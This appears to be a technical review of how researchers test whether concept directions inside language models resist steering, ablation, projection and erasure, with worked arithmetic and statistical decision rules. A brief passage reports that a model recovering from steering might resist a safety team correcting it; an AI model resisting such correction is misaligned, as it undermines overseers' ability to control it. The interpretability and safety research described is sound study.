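# Testing whether a concept inside a language model resists counter-interventions

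## What a concept direction is and what it means for one to resist

A large language model computes its answers using long lists of numbers. Researchers can often find patterns in those numbers that go with a recognisable concept, such as a topic like cooking, an emotion like fear, or a habit like flattering the user. They can use such a pattern to estimate whether the concept is present while the model runs, and to try to strengthen or weaken it. Sometimes an attempt to remove or reverse the concept has no effect, or the effect doesn't last. This may be because of how the model represents the concept, or because of a problem with the attempt. Telling these apart requires being clear about what a concept inside a model is.

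### Activations and the residual stream

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts one token after another. It represents each token as a vector, an ordered list of numbers, and revises that vector in a series of steps called layers. These vectors are the model's activations. Llama-3.1-8B, a fairly small open model from Meta, has 32 layers and 4,096 numbers per token in each layer.

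A layer does not replace the vector it receives. It contains attention heads, which move information from one token's position to another's, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which transforms the vector at each position separately. The model adds their outputs to a running total. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this total the residual stream and describe it as a communication channel: it does no processing of its own, and all layers communicate through it. In symbols, the activation after layer ℓ is

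h = h₀ + (everything that attention heads and MLPs have added up to layer ℓ)

where h₀ is the vector the token started with.

Because the stream is a sum, a researcher can add a vector to it just as a layer does. Anything added stays in the stream unless a later layer deletes it, and Elhage and colleagues saw hints that some heads and MLP neurons do this by writing the negative of what they read. A vector added at layer 10 may therefore reach layer 30 intact, or later components may copy, transform or cancel it on the way.

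### Estimating a concept direction

Davarmanesh, Wilson and Radhakrishnan (2026), in *Efficient and accurate steering of Large Language Models through attention-guided feature learning*, break the search for a concept into three steps. The researcher first writes two sets of prompts, one that brings the concept into play and one that does not. The next step is to choose which token's activation to record at each layer, often the last token's. Finally, some procedure finds a vector that separates the two sets of activations. The simplest procedure is to average each set and subtract:

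v = (mean activation with the concept) − (mean activation without it)

This difference of means, v, is the concept direction. When there is no matched set without the concept, researchers commonly subtract the average over the whole dataset instead, as *Understanding Reasoning in Thinking Language Models via Steering Vectors* (2025) explains.

In a two-coordinate example, two texts about cooking give the activations (4, 5) and (6, 7), with mean (5, 6), and two texts about other things give (1, 3) and (3, 1), with mean (2, 2). The difference between the means is v = (5, 6) − (2, 2) = (3, 4). Dividing v by its length, 5, gives u = (0.6, 0.8), which has the same direction and length 1. The dot product u · h, the sum of the products of matching coordinates, measures how much cooking an activation h contains. The mean cooking activation scores 0.6 × 5 + 0.8 × 6 = 7.8, and the mean of the others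 scores 2.8.

In practice, a concept direction is much shorter than the activations, unlike in the toy example, where they are about the same length. *FearCaut-Qwen* (2026), a study of steering towards fear in a model that handles both images and text, reports average activation lengths of roughly 244 to 391 at the layers in question, compared with 33 to 59 for the directions.

The result is an estimate, and another method can give a different direction. A researcher can also train a classifier on the two sets of activations and use its weights as the direction. *When is Your LLM Steerable?* (2026) presents this method alongside the difference of means. Liu (2026), in *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering*, used both methods to derive directions for three kinds of reasoning failure in Llama-3.1-8B. The directions differed but classified the failures about equally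 well (51.2% and 51.5% correct, where guessing gives 33.3%). Good separation therefore doesn't establish which direction to intervene on.

The procedure also presumes that the model represents the concept as a direction. In their survey of research on model internals, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) treat this as a hypothesis with good support for some concepts and clear counterexamples for others. They also warn that a direction that steers a model towards or away from refusing requests may not be the only representation of refusal, or a complete one. This matters for testing resistance because a researcher can completely remove one representation of a concept and see no change if the model has others.

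### Reading, steering, removing and switching off

A **probe** is a classifier that a researcher trains to predict the concept from activations. In its simplest, linear form it computes

score = w · h + b

where w is a vector of learned weights and b shifts the cut-off. In the toy example u can serve as w, and b can be −5.3, which puts the cut-off halfway between the two averages. Suppose the model is answering a question about probability and its activation is (4, 2). Then u · h is 4, the score is −1.3, and the probe reads "not cooking".

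**Steering** adds a multiple of the direction while the model runs, usually at every token it generates:

h′ = h + αv

The number α sets the strength. Positive values should promote the concept and negative ones suppress it. With α = 1, the activation (4, 2) becomes (7, 6), and the probe's score rises to 3.7, well within the range the probe classifies as cooking.

Steering strengths can be compared only when their units are comparable, so a report that steering at strength 1 had no effect means little by itself. In *FearCaut-Qwen*, one unit is the length of the concept direction, which is the average difference between a threatening scene and a neutral one. *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?* (2026) instead defines strength as a fraction of the activation's length, so that models of different sizes get comparable pushes. With the lengths found in *FearCaut-Qwen*, one unit on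 the activation scale would be about seven times as strong as one unit on the direction scale, which is enough to produce degenerate text.

**Direction removal** sets to zero the part of the activation that lies along the direction:

h′ = h − (u · h)u

The steered activation (7, 6) has a reading of 9 along u, so removal subtracts 9 × (0.6, 0.8) = (5.4, 7.2) and leaves (1.6, −1.2), whose reading along u is zero. Removal takes the unsteered activation (4, 2) to the same point. It therefore removes both what the researcher added along u and what the model already had there. Subtracting v from the steered activation would instead restore (4, 2).

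**Component ablation** acts on a part of the model. The researcher picks an attention head, for instance, and replaces its output a with a fixed value ā, either zero or an average:

h′ = h − a + ā

If one attention head supplies (2, 1) of the activation (4, 2), setting its output to zero leaves (2, 1). The part removed can also be a feature learned by a sparse autoencoder, a second network that researchers train to break activations down into many patterns. These patterns, called features, are mostly inactive and often interpretable.

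A direction that detects a concept does not necessarily control it. Barez and colleagues point out that a probe can succeed by using information left over from earlier processing that no later layer uses, or some other property that happens to accompany the concept. In *Inverted Detection and Control in Steering Vectors*, Torop, Masoomi and Dy (2026) computed mean-difference directions for individual attention heads in three models and across five concepts. Some of these directions separated texts with the concept from texts without it very well, but adding them reliably suppressed the concept. A researcher who subtracted such a direction to weaken the concept would strengthen it, and might mistake this sign error for evidence that the concept resisted the intervention.

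### A concept put in and a concept found

Resistance can come up in two quite different situations, depending on how the concept got there.

In the induced case, steering puts the concept into the model. McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) strengthened features unrelated to the question in *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, such as a feature for culinary terms during a question about organising closets, or one for body positions during a question about probability. Combining these examples, a researcher might steer a model towards cooking while it explains how to work out the chance of rolling two sixes, and the model might start to talk about recipes.

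Here the researcher knows exactly which vector causes the effect, at which layer and at what strength. Switching the steering off would end the effect, but the researcher would learn nothing from it. Subtracting the same vector at the same layer is equivalent, as the arithmetic above shows. An informative counter-intervention (any change meant to remove, weaken or reverse the concept) leaves the steering on and acts somewhere else. It might remove the cooking direction ten layers later, steer against cooking there, or ablate the heads that carry the topic forward. Any of these can fail simply because, by the later layer, other components have already used the added vector to compute results along other directions, and the recipe sentences the model has produced are now part of its input.

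In the probed case, a probe finds a concept already in the model. Liu studies what he calls overthinking, where the model answers a medical exam question correctly in at least 60% of sampled attempts but reaches a wrong answer in some long chains of reasoning. A probe distinguished these failures from other kinds with 71.6% accuracy. That result is modest, since always guessing the more common class gives 66.7%, and the probe's accuracy is 62.3% if both classes count equally, but it is statistically far from chance. The counter-interventions are steering against the direction, removing it, or ablating components that seem to write it.

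With a probed concept, there is no added vector to remove, and the researcher's only evidence is a classifier's accuracy. There is also no untouched version of the model to serve as a target, whereas the obvious target for the recipe-talking model is its answer without steering. If the attempt fails, it may also be because the direction tracks something that merely accompanies the concept, in which case the test never affected the concept itself.

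### Three results that all go by the name of resistance

"Resists" describes a result, not an effort by the concept, and people use the word for at least three different results. In the earlier example of a model steered towards cooking, the researcher might now remove the cooking direction at a later layer.

A probe may still detect cooking in the activations after an attempt to remove it. Liu's results include a similar case. Removing three directions appeared to cut a classifier's accuracy at sorting failures into three types from 51.4% to 25.8%, but Liu had fitted the directions on the same data he used for the check. With directions fitted on one part of the data and evaluated on another, accuracy fell by only 0.2 percentage points, so the classifier could still identify the failure types almost as well as before. *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (2026) reports a successful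 removal. After gender was erased from representations of short biographies, three new kinds of probe, each trained from scratch, predicted it with accuracy within 0.6 to 3.1 percentage points of the 53.7% expected from always guessing the majority. They could still identify the person's profession more than 73% of the time. Training new probes matters because an old one may fail only because it relied on the direction that was removed.

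The behaviour may also stay the same, with the model still talking about recipes. Liu tried 29 configurations of steering on 1,273 medical questions, and none reliably improved accuracy. But average accuracy can stay flat even when many individual answers change. In *On Reasoning Correctness Directions* (2026), steering along directions for correct reasoning turned some wrong answers into right ones and some right answers into wrong ones, so the model's behaviour clearly changed even though its accuracy did not consistently improve.

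The remaining possibility is that the behaviour changes and then returns. For example, the answer begins with dice but returns to recipes two sentences later. McKenzie and colleagues saw a return in 3.8% of steered responses from Llama-3.3-70B, but with the roles reversed. In their study, steering was the intervention, and the model returned to the original question.

These results can occur separately. The probe may detect cooking in a model that talks sensibly about dice, and the model may keep producing recipes after the probe stops detecting cooking. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026), a review, warns that steering may suppress visible symptoms without changing the underlying computation. Conversely, Barez and colleagues caution that a model may still use the information in a direction even if its behaviour survives the direction's removal, because a redundant copy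 or another pathway can sustain the behaviour. A report that a concept resisted therefore needs to state both the intervention and the measurement, and it is best to decide before the test how large a shift would count as movement.

### What depends on the answer

Steering is an attractive way to correct a model because it needs no retraining and a developer can switch it on after deployment. If steering cannot shift a harmful concept, the developer has to retrain the model or settle for monitoring it. Monitoring may still help. Liu could not steer the medical errors away, but a probe for correctness in the same model gave some help in deciding which answers to withhold, scoring 0.61 on new questions, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Resistance to steering may also have benefits. McKenzie and colleagues note that a model that recovers from steering might withstand an attacker who tampers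 with its activations, but might also resist a safety team that steers it for good reasons.

Wrongly concluding that a concept can't be moved does a different kind of harm, because it hides an intervention that works. Davarmanesh and colleagues tested 512 concepts on Llama-3.1-8B, keeping the prompts and the learning method fixed and varying only which token's activation they used to extract the direction. They compared four formatting tokens that end every prompt. For fears, such as a fear of marriage, directions from one token steered about three quarters of the concepts, and directions from another steered about a tenth. For moods, the token that had worked well for fears reached about 73%, while one that had worked badly reached 99%. Choosing the token separately at each layer raised the average success rate from 49.3%, under an earlier fixed choice, to 78.2%. With further changes to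 the method it reached about 95%, so hundreds of concepts that had looked unsteerable in that model could be steered.

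## Deciding in advance what would count as a shift

An intervention can appear to do nothing because the concept did not shift, because the researcher measured something the intervention doesn't affect, or because the sample was too small to reveal a change. To tell these apart, the researcher decides before the test what to measure, how large a shift would matter, how strong the interventions may be, and how much harm to the model's other abilities is acceptable.

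### What to measure

For the model steered towards cooking, the outcome could be a probe's score or the share of answers that mention recipes. These can disagree, so the researcher has to say which one decides the test. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) examined three concepts in three models. Probes transferred from one model to another kept most of their accuracy, but mean-difference directions usually lost more of their steering effect. Part of that loss may come from the mapping between models. The study's advice is to check how well a probe's direction steers before using it for steering.

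Liu's figures show how much movement a nearly flat average can hide. In one steering configuration, accuracy fell from 66.5% to 64.8%, a change that chance could easily produce. Yet the model now got right 29.7% of the questions it had previously got wrong, and got wrong 17.5% of those it had previously got right. *Does a Learned Corrector Beat a Simple Retreat?* (2026), a robotics study, gives the identity that connects such figures:

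net change = ρ(1 − b) − βb

Here b is the success rate without the intervention, ρ is the share of failures that the intervention turns into successes, and β is the share of successes that it turns into failures. For Liu's configuration, this gives a small drop in accuracy, 0.297 × 0.335 − 0.175 × 0.665 = −0.017. The intervention therefore had almost no effect if the outcome is accuracy, but it may have had a considerable effect if the outcome is the number of answers that changed. That count needs its own baseline, because a model that samples its words at random changes some answers from run to run without any intervention.

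The form of the question matters too, because a behaviour may move as intended in a multiple-choice test but not in ordinary writing. Raj (2026), in *How Far Can You Steer?*, steered seven behaviours up and down in four models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, scoring most tests by multiple choice. For three of the behaviours, the models also wrote free answers, which another model graded from 0 to 4. Sycophancy followed the steering, with an average grade of 1.35 after steering against it, 2.29 without steering and 2.77 after steering towards it. Hallucination rose from 1.86 to about 2.08 whichever way Raj steered.

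### The smallest shift that matters

A large enough sample can detect a shift too small to matter, so the researcher needs a threshold, d, which statisticians call the smallest effect size of interest. *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* (Patra and Jha, 2026), a review of statistical practice, gives the example of a school district that decides a reading app must raise scores by at least 0.2 standard deviations to be worth its cost. In a trial with 100 pupils per group, the average gain is 0.30, with a 90% confidence interval (the range of values reasonably compatible with the data) from 0.07 to 0.53. In a trial with 10,000 per group, the gain is 0.03 and the interval runs from 0.007 to 0.053. Both results are statistically significant, with the same p-value of 0.034. But the large trial shows that the gain is too small to justify the cost, while the small trial doesn't settle whether the gain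 reaches 0.2.

The same comparison gives three possible verdicts on an intervention against a concept. Counting a shift as positive when the concept weakens as intended, the intervention's result is:

- **moved** if the whole confidence interval lies above d;
- **bounded** if the whole interval lies below d;
- **undecided** if the interval includes d.

A bounded concept may still have shifted a little. A non-significant result is not enough for this verdict, since an interval from −2 to 8 includes zero but a shift of 8 remains plausible. Patra and Jha explain that researchers generally use the 90% interval here because the test checks each end separately, with a 5% risk of error at each.

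An interval around −20 would also lie below d, although the concept has changed. A full equivalence test therefore also requires the interval to stay above −d. Otherwise a sign error, which is easy to make with Torop and colleagues' directions, would count as resistance.

Researchers need to set the threshold for a shift before they see the data, because afterwards they could choose a margin that makes almost any result look negligible. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) reports the narrowest margin the data would support for each of its null results. Because these margins came from the data, the study uses them only to rule out larger effects, and it treats a result as inconclusive when the margin is too wide to defend as negligible.

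How d is chosen also matters. The robotics study set its margin at 5 percentage points, based on how much results had varied between earlier rounds. The study acknowledges that "equivalent" then means only that the benchmark cannot distinguish the two conditions. For a harmful concept, a better basis for d is the smallest reduction that would change what a developer does.

Even with d fixed, the verdict can depend on what counts as one data point. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026), a study of models that become broadly harmful after narrow training, set a band of ±0.4 standard deviations before the run and calls a result inside it a "bounded absence". But its 195 measurements came from only 75 prompts, and measurements that share a prompt are not independent. The study acknowledges that the result no longer clears the band comfortably when each prompt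 counts as one data point.

### How hard to push, and at what cost

Strong enough steering changes almost any model's output, even if it only makes the output incoherent. A claim of resistance therefore needs a maximum strength and a limit on damage. Raj's procedure combines the two. For each behaviour, Raj tried strengths from −2 to 2 and measured accuracy on three general benchmarks of academic knowledge, school science and everyday reasoning. A strength was admissible only if the lower end of the confidence interval for the change in accuracy stayed above −1 percentage point on every benchmark. Raj chose the admissible strength with the largest effect on the behaviour, then repeated the selection with limits of 3 and 5 points.

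With a limit of 1 point, the procedure left the model unsteered in 32 of the 56 combinations of model, behaviour and steering direction (up or down), because no strength was both useful and admissible. This happened once with a limit of 3 points and never with a limit of 5. Depending on the limit, a researcher could therefore use the same measurements to report resistance to steering in most of these cases or in none. Raj notes that the 1-point limit is also partly a test of sample size, because uncertainty alone can push the lower end of an interval below −1 point.

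Even when damage stays within the limit, a shift may come from general disruption rather than from the concept. Controls are needed to distinguish the two causes.

### From one intervention to a set

The question "Does the concept shift under any intervention?" is ambiguous, because "any" can mean "at least one", so that a single success is enough for a yes, or "every", so that a single bounded result is enough for a no. Here, a concept is movable relative to a set of interventions if at least one of them moves it, and immovable if it is bounded under all of them.

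In an invented example, a researcher steers a model towards cooking, then tries to stop it from talking about recipes. The outcome is the percentage of answers that mention recipes, and d is 5 percentage points.

| Intervention | Reduction (points) | Confidence interval | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removing the cooking direction at one later layer | 1 | −2 to 4 | Bounded |
| Steering against cooking | 3 | −2 to 8 | Undecided |
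| Removing the direction at every later layer | 12 | 8 to 16 | Moved |

The concept is movable, because repeated removal moved it, but not by every intervention, since the effect of a single removal was bounded. Most real results are likely to be mixed in this way. A developer who reads only "movable" learns that some intervention works, but not which one, so the report has to give the verdict for each intervention.

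Without the third test, the concept would be classed as undecided rather than immovable, because steering against cooking might reduce recipe answers by as much as 8 points. More prompts could settle whether it is immovable. The width of a confidence interval is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of independent prompts. If the estimate stayed at 3 points, reducing the distance from the estimate to the upper end from 5 points to below 2 would take more than six times as many prompts.

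Repeating an intervention does not always produce more of the intended shift. In *On Reasoning Correctness Directions*, steering before every arithmetic step, or at several positions, changed more of the model's answers than steering once, but the main effect was that the model did worse on more problems.

### Many attempts and lucky ones

The more interventions a researcher tries, the likelier it is that one will seem to work by luck. If each of 29 independent tests has a 5% chance of a false success, the chance of at least one is

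1 − 0.95²⁹ ≈ 0.77

or about 77%. Liu's 29 configurations were not independent, since they shared a model and many of the same questions, but a lone success among them would still have been weak evidence. The three verdicts give some protection, because an interval must clear d and not merely zero. With a 90% interval, the risk of a false "moved" reaches 5% per test only when the true shift is exactly d.

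*Inconsistent multiple testing corrections* (2024) argues that researchers need to tighten the threshold when they claim that at least one of several effects is real, but not when they draw a separate conclusion about each. By that argument, the claim that at least one intervention moves this concept needs a tighter threshold.

A claim of immovability, by contrast, needs no correction for the number of tests. The researcher can make it wrongly only if an intervention that really shifts the concept by d or more gives a bounded result, and the chance of that is at most 5%, however many other interventions are in the set. But adding interventions makes the verdict harder to reach. Suppose the concept does not move and each test has a 90% chance of showing this. Then 29 independent tests will all come out bounded only about 5% of the time (0.9²⁹ ≈ 0.05). A large set of interventions therefore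 needs a large sample for each, or the likely verdict is undecided.

Choosing the best of many strengths also tends to exaggerate its effect, because part of its lead is usually luck. To avoid this, researchers can choose the strength on one sample and test it unchanged on another. Raj did this with 109 settings. On a scale where 1 is certainty about the answer, the average effect on behaviour was 0.125 in the first sample and 0.124 in the second, so luck had contributed very little.

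The damage limits held up less well in the second sample. With a limit of 1 point, 23 of the 24 combinations that Raj steered still shifted the behaviour, but only 9 also stayed within the limit. With a limit of 3 points, 40 of 55 did both, and with 5 points, 43 of 56. A researcher who had used only the first sample would often have underestimated the damage.

### Fixing the rules before the test

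In *What Would Falsify It?*, Eftekharizadeh (2026) proposes an evidence standard for claims about what a model uses when it explains its own answers. In the experiments, the prompt included a sentence saying that an expert chose a particular wrong answer. With this cue, three models gave that answer 64 to 68 percentage points more often, but their explanations seldom mentioned the expert. Eftekharizadeh wanted to know whether the computation behind the explanation still uses the cue.

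The main test finds a direction for the cue and either erases it or replaces its value with its value under a different cue. The outcome is how far the model's next-word probabilities move towards those it would give if the prompt itself contained the other cue, where 1 means they move the full distance.

Eftekharizadeh divided 2,116 questions into 202 for development, 298 for settling the remaining choices and 1,616 for the test, and fixed the decision rule before opening the test data. The layer had to be the one where the cue was easiest to read, not the one where the intervention worked best. An effect counted only if it met three conditions:

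- its confidence interval excluded zero;
- a control direction, fitted in the same way but with scrambled cue labels or drawn at random to match the activations' statistics, reproduced less than half of it, even at the upper end of the confidence interval;
- the control's own effect stayed within ±0.10.

The software also blocked repeat runs on the test data, so the rule did not rest on good intentions alone.

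These precautions changed the conclusions. In Llama-3.2-1B, erasing the cue direction had an effect of 0.0018 (interval 0.0003 to 0.0035) on the sample used for settling choices, but on the test sample the effect was −0.0006 and the interval included zero. In Llama-3.2-3B, an effect of 0.0028 held up on the test sample, but the direction fitted to scrambled labels reproduced 61% to 76% of it, so the result failed. Replacing the cue in Llama-3.2-1B did pass. Eftekharizadeh then found that this intervention had changed the activations roughly three to twelve times as much as the controls, and reported both the pass and the problem without changing the rule.

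The standard has two further rules for any test of resistance. The researcher may not keep raising the intervention's strength until something changes, because that is a search for a positive result. And a failed test supports only the conclusion "not established". This was clearest in the written explanations, which in Qwen3-1.7B stayed exactly the same in 1,126 of 1,164 test cases. Identical text was poor evidence that nothing had happened, because the model always wrote its most probable next word. A shift in the probabilities changed the text only if a different word became the most probable.

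The probabilities support a firmer conclusion. Erasing the cue in the same model gave an interval from −0.0029 to 0.0030, so the effect is bounded for any d above 0.003. This result covers only one edit at one layer, and the explanation might still depend on the cue through another route.

A plan can also state what each unwelcome result would mean. For *Activation Steering Transfer to Agents* (2026), the researchers wrote a dated plan before every paid experiment, including what they would conclude from a null or adverse outcome. They say they would have preferred not to reach two of the verdicts they later published.

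### Fifty-three traits, steered upwards

The difference these definitions make is easiest to see in a large survey. In *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist*, Zeng, Emami and Choi (2026) sorted 53 traits by how two open models, Qwen3-8B and gpt-oss-20b, responded to steering. They drew the traits from four domains: a clinician's manner, general style and personality, teaching young children, and carrying out tasks as an agent. *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) had covered 50 behaviours, ranging from pirate personas to punctuation.

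For each trait, they took the difference of means between answers prompted to show it and answers prompted to avoid it. They added this vector at strengths of 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2 and 2.5, usually at five to seven layers, and had gpt-oss-20b score how strongly each answer expressed the trait, from 0 to 100. They based the label on the baseline, which is the average score without steering, and the gain, which is the rise in score from strength 0 to 2.5, averaged over the layers.

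- A trait is natural if its baseline is at least 70 and its gain at most 10.
- It is steerable if its baseline is below 70 and its gain at least 10, with scores tending to rise with strength in at least one layer.
- It is intractable if its baseline is below 70 and its gain at most 10, or if the procedure yields no usable vector.

| Domain | Traits | Qwen3-8B: steerable / natural / intractable | Average gain | gpt-oss-20b: steerable / natural / intractable | Average gain |
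|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinician | 17 | 10 / 6 / 1 | 18.39 | 10 / 6 / 1 | 11.56 |
| General | 19 | 16 / 3 / 0 | 21.36 | 7 / 7 / 4 | 11.30 |
| Teaching | 8 | 2 / 6 / 0 | 8.09 | 1 / 7 / 0 | 3.66 |
| Agent | 9 | 0 / 9 / 0 | 3.78 | 0 / 9 / 0 | 2.42 |

The general traits for gpt-oss-20b add up to 18 because the counts leave out "evil". The model refused to write the examples needed to build a vector for that trait, so the standard procedure had no vector to steer with, although one from a related model later worked. "Intractable" covers both a trait that the standard procedure could not test and traits that barely responded to steering, and only those that barely responded could count as bounded.

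Zeng and colleagues tested how much the labels depend on the cutoffs. Changing the gain cutoff to 5 or 15 relabelled at most 10 traits per model, and the broad pattern held, with almost all the agent traits still natural and the general traits still the most steerable. They also report that moving the baseline cutoff from 70 to 65 or 75 changed no labels, even though five traits in Qwen3-8B and one in gpt-oss-20b have baselines within 5 points of 70. This seems to conflict with the definitions, under which a natural trait with a baseline of 72, for example, would become intractable at a cutoff of 75.

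The gain cutoff serves as d, but the labels are based on point estimates. The researchers kept the individual scores for only 22 of the traits and give no error bars for the gains, so they cannot separate bounded traits from undecided ones. "Optimistic" in gpt-oss-20b is a borderline case. It has a baseline of 76.0 and a gain of 10.3, so it fits none of the three definitions, though the researchers treat it as steerable.

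Averaging over layers makes it hard to tell whether at least one intervention worked or all of them did. If steering raised a trait by 40 points at one layer and had no effect at four others, the average gain would be 8 points, below the cutoff, even though one intervention clearly worked.

The most important limit is that Zeng and colleagues steered only upwards. A trait with a baseline of 95 has 5 points left to gain, so its gain had to fall below the cutoff of 10 however responsive the trait was. Its "natural" label shows that the model already has the trait, but not whether a researcher could suppress it. The cutoff also has no lower limit, so "humorous" in gpt-oss-20b appears among the most natural traits even though steering towards it lowered its score by 27.4 points.

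Zeng and colleagues say they ran no systematic tests with negative strengths. Raj's results for refusal suggest what such tests might show. In free writing, steering towards refusal did not raise the average refusal grade, which fell from 2.62 to 2.51, while steering against refusal lowered it to 2.25.

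## Removing the concept: ablation, projection and erasure

Taking a concept out of the activations and seeing what is left tests resistance more directly than steering does. The simplest methods switch off one part of the model, and the most ambitious try to leave nothing that any probe could use to detect the concept. Any guarantee that the concept is gone covers only certain probes at a certain place in the model, so the model can still retain the concept even when the removal works as intended.

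### Switching off a component

The effect of ablating a component depends on whether its output is replaced with zero or with an average. The earlier head supplies (2, 1) of the activation (4, 2). If its average output over many texts is (1.5, 1), replacing its output with zero leaves (2, 1), as before, while using the average leaves (3.5, 2). Using the average removes only what the head adds for this particular text. Using zero also removes what the head adds to every text, which later layers may depend on, so it can change the model's behaviour for reasons unrelated to cooking. But if most of the averaged texts are about cooking, using the average adds the cooking concept back to the activation.

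Either way, the ablated part no longer passes on anything specific to the text, but other parts still can. Suppose two heads each add 3 to the cooking reading, and the model talks about recipes whenever the total exceeds 2. Ablating either head leaves a reading of 3, so the model still talks about recipes. Both heads look irrelevant when tested one at a time, although together they are the whole cause. Testing pairs would reveal this, but Llama-3.1-8B has 1,024 heads, which makes more than half a million pairs.

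*Many Are My Names* (Danilov, Nourbakhsh and colleagues, 2026) studies how Gemma-3-4B, a small open model from Google, represents the speaker it writes as, which can be its default assistant, a role-play persona or a character in a story. In a preliminary check, ablating a single sparse-autoencoder feature rarely changed the behaviour the researchers knew it was tied to. The paper gives two reasons why this kind of ablation understates a feature's role. The autoencoder often splits one concept across several features, so ablating one leaves the others in place. The model also uses the same information at several tokens, so it can recover at one position what the researcher removed at another.

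They steered instead, adding and subtracting each feature's direction at twice its peak activation. Redundancy is less of a problem with steering, because a strong enough push along one feature's direction can produce the behaviour whatever the other features do. Subtracting either of two early features returned the model from literary role-play to the assistant's ordinary manner, and subtracting both had the strongest effect.

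Steering, by contrast, shows that a direction can produce a behaviour, but not that the model normally relies on that direction. At this strength it is also unspecific, since 36 of 50 random directions at the same layer had some consistent effect on the text. Strong steering can therefore overstate a component's role, whereas ablating one component can understate it.

### Taking out one direction

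Direction removal, h′ = h − (u · h)u, acts on the whole activation, so it doesn't matter which component wrote the concept there. Afterwards a probe that used only u gives every activation the same score. For any other linear probe, with weights w, the algebra gives

w · h′ = w · h − (w · u)(u · h) = (w − (w · u)u) · h

The probe loses the part of its weights that lies along u and keeps the rest. It can still detect the concept only if the other directions carry information about it.

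In an example with two-coordinate activations, half the texts are about cooking. Their activations have mean (2, 1), and those of the other texts have mean (−2, −1). Each coordinate has independent, normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 1. The best probe's accuracy is Φ(m), where m is half the distance between the two means and Φ(m) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below m.

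| What the probe can use | m | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Both coordinates | √5 ≈ 2.24 | 98.7% |
| First coordinate only | 2 | 97.7% |
| Second coordinate only | 1 | 84.1% |

If a researcher removes the first coordinate, a probe can still be right 84% of the time, even though adding the second coordinate to the first improves accuracy by only one percentage point.

Removing the difference-of-means direction works better. Here v = (4, 2) and u = (2, 1)/√5. A cooking activation of (3, 1) becomes (0.2, −0.4), and the means of both classes move to (0, 0). The remaining variation runs along (−1, 2) and is the same for both classes, so linear probes are at chance, and in this example nonlinear probes are too.

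This depends on having the right direction. If the estimated direction is off by 10 degrees, the means stay √5 × sin 10° ≈ 0.39 from the midpoint, and a new probe reaches 65% accuracy. A small estimation error is enough to make a removable concept look resistant, and the only sign of the error may be that new probes do better than chance on fresh data.

### Removing it from the vector or from the model

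When the concept comes from steering, a researcher can apply the removal formula either to the steering vector, before adding it to the activations, or to the activations themselves while the model runs. In *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking*, Kocielnik, Song and colleagues (2026) did both with four open models of 7 to 8 billion parameters.

One study measured how steering changed models' answers to questionnaires about risk and their choices in two simple gambling games. Directions taken from descriptions of risk-loving people usually changed the answers but not the choices in the games. Directions taken from the models' own choices in the games changed those choices a great deal and the answers very little.

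The researchers then asked whether directions that changed the same outcome worked through one another. They removed one group of directions and measured how much of another group's steering effect was left. They removed the directions either from the steering vector alone or from the activations at every layer and token.

| Source of the steering direction | Outcome | Effect left after editing the vector | Effect left after editing the activations |
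|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions for the game | Play | about 92% | 61% |
| The model's own choices | Play | about 92% | 40% |
| Descriptions of risk-loving people | Questionnaire | 72% | 38% |
| General personality profiles | Questionnaire | 76% | 32% |

Removing a direction u from a steering vector can give a different result from removing u from the model's activations. If the vector has no component along u, removing u from it changes nothing. But later layers may respond to the vector by writing along u, and removing u from the activations at every layer deletes that response too. Editing the vector therefore shows what it contains, but not what its effect depends on in later layers. Editing the activations shows the latter and tests whether an induced concept withstands removal. It is also the only one of the two operations available for a concept found with a probe.

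The questionnaire results also show redundancy between directions. Removing the other groups from the vector one at a time left about three quarters of the effect, while removing them all left 7% of it for the descriptions of risk-loving people and 33% for the personality profiles.

Removing more from the activations can make the result harder to interpret. Kocielnik and colleagues also removed twelve directions for superficial features, such as quantities and answer formats, while the models filled in questionnaires. The steering effect disappeared, but removing twelve random directions left it intact. However, the targeted removal also shifted unsteered models' answers, so it may have disrupted their ability to answer rather than a representation of risk.

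The result also depends on where the edit is made. In a generation experiment, *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* intervened after the final layer, because attention to unedited tokens in later layers partly undoes an edit made in an earlier layer. If an effect survives removal of the concept at one layer or token, it may have come from another layer or token.

### Removing again with a new probe

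Removing one direction can leave another that a probe can still use. *Null It Out* (Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues, 2020) introduced iterative nullspace projection (INLP) to remove these remaining directions too. INLP trains a linear probe, removes the direction the probe used, trains a new probe on what is left, and repeats until no new probe beats always guessing the most common class. In the two-coordinate example, if the first probe relied only on the first coordinate, the second probe would find the second coordinate.

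"Null It Out" tested INLP on GloVe vectors, an older representation that gives each word a single fixed vector. A linear probe separated words with male associations from words with female associations perfectly before removal, but with only 49.3% accuracy after 35 rounds. Ten rounds of INLP, which learns the directions to remove from data, reduced accuracy to 54.4%, while removing ten directions chosen by hand, such as "he" minus "she", left it at 80.7%.

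INLP makes linear probes fail, but Ravfogel and colleagues say explicitly that it doesn't protect against nonlinear ones. A small neural network trained on the same edited vectors still recovered gender with 85.0% accuracy. Another nonlinear probe, a support vector machine, performed at chance, so a researcher who had tried only that one would have thought the removal was complete.

The repeated rounds also delete other information. When Ravfogel and colleagues used 300 probes on biographies represented by BERT, a language model from 2018, accuracy at identifying the person's profession fell from 80.9% to 75.2%. Haghighatkhah, Fokkens and colleagues (2022) found in *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* that so many rounds may be unnecessary. On word vectors, a single step that removed the difference between the class means protected against linear probes about as well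 as 35 rounds of INLP and disturbed the relations between other words less.

### Linear erasure with the least change

Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023) proved in *LEACE* that no linear probe can beat a constant guess if and only if every class has the same mean activation, which explains why a single removal can be enough.

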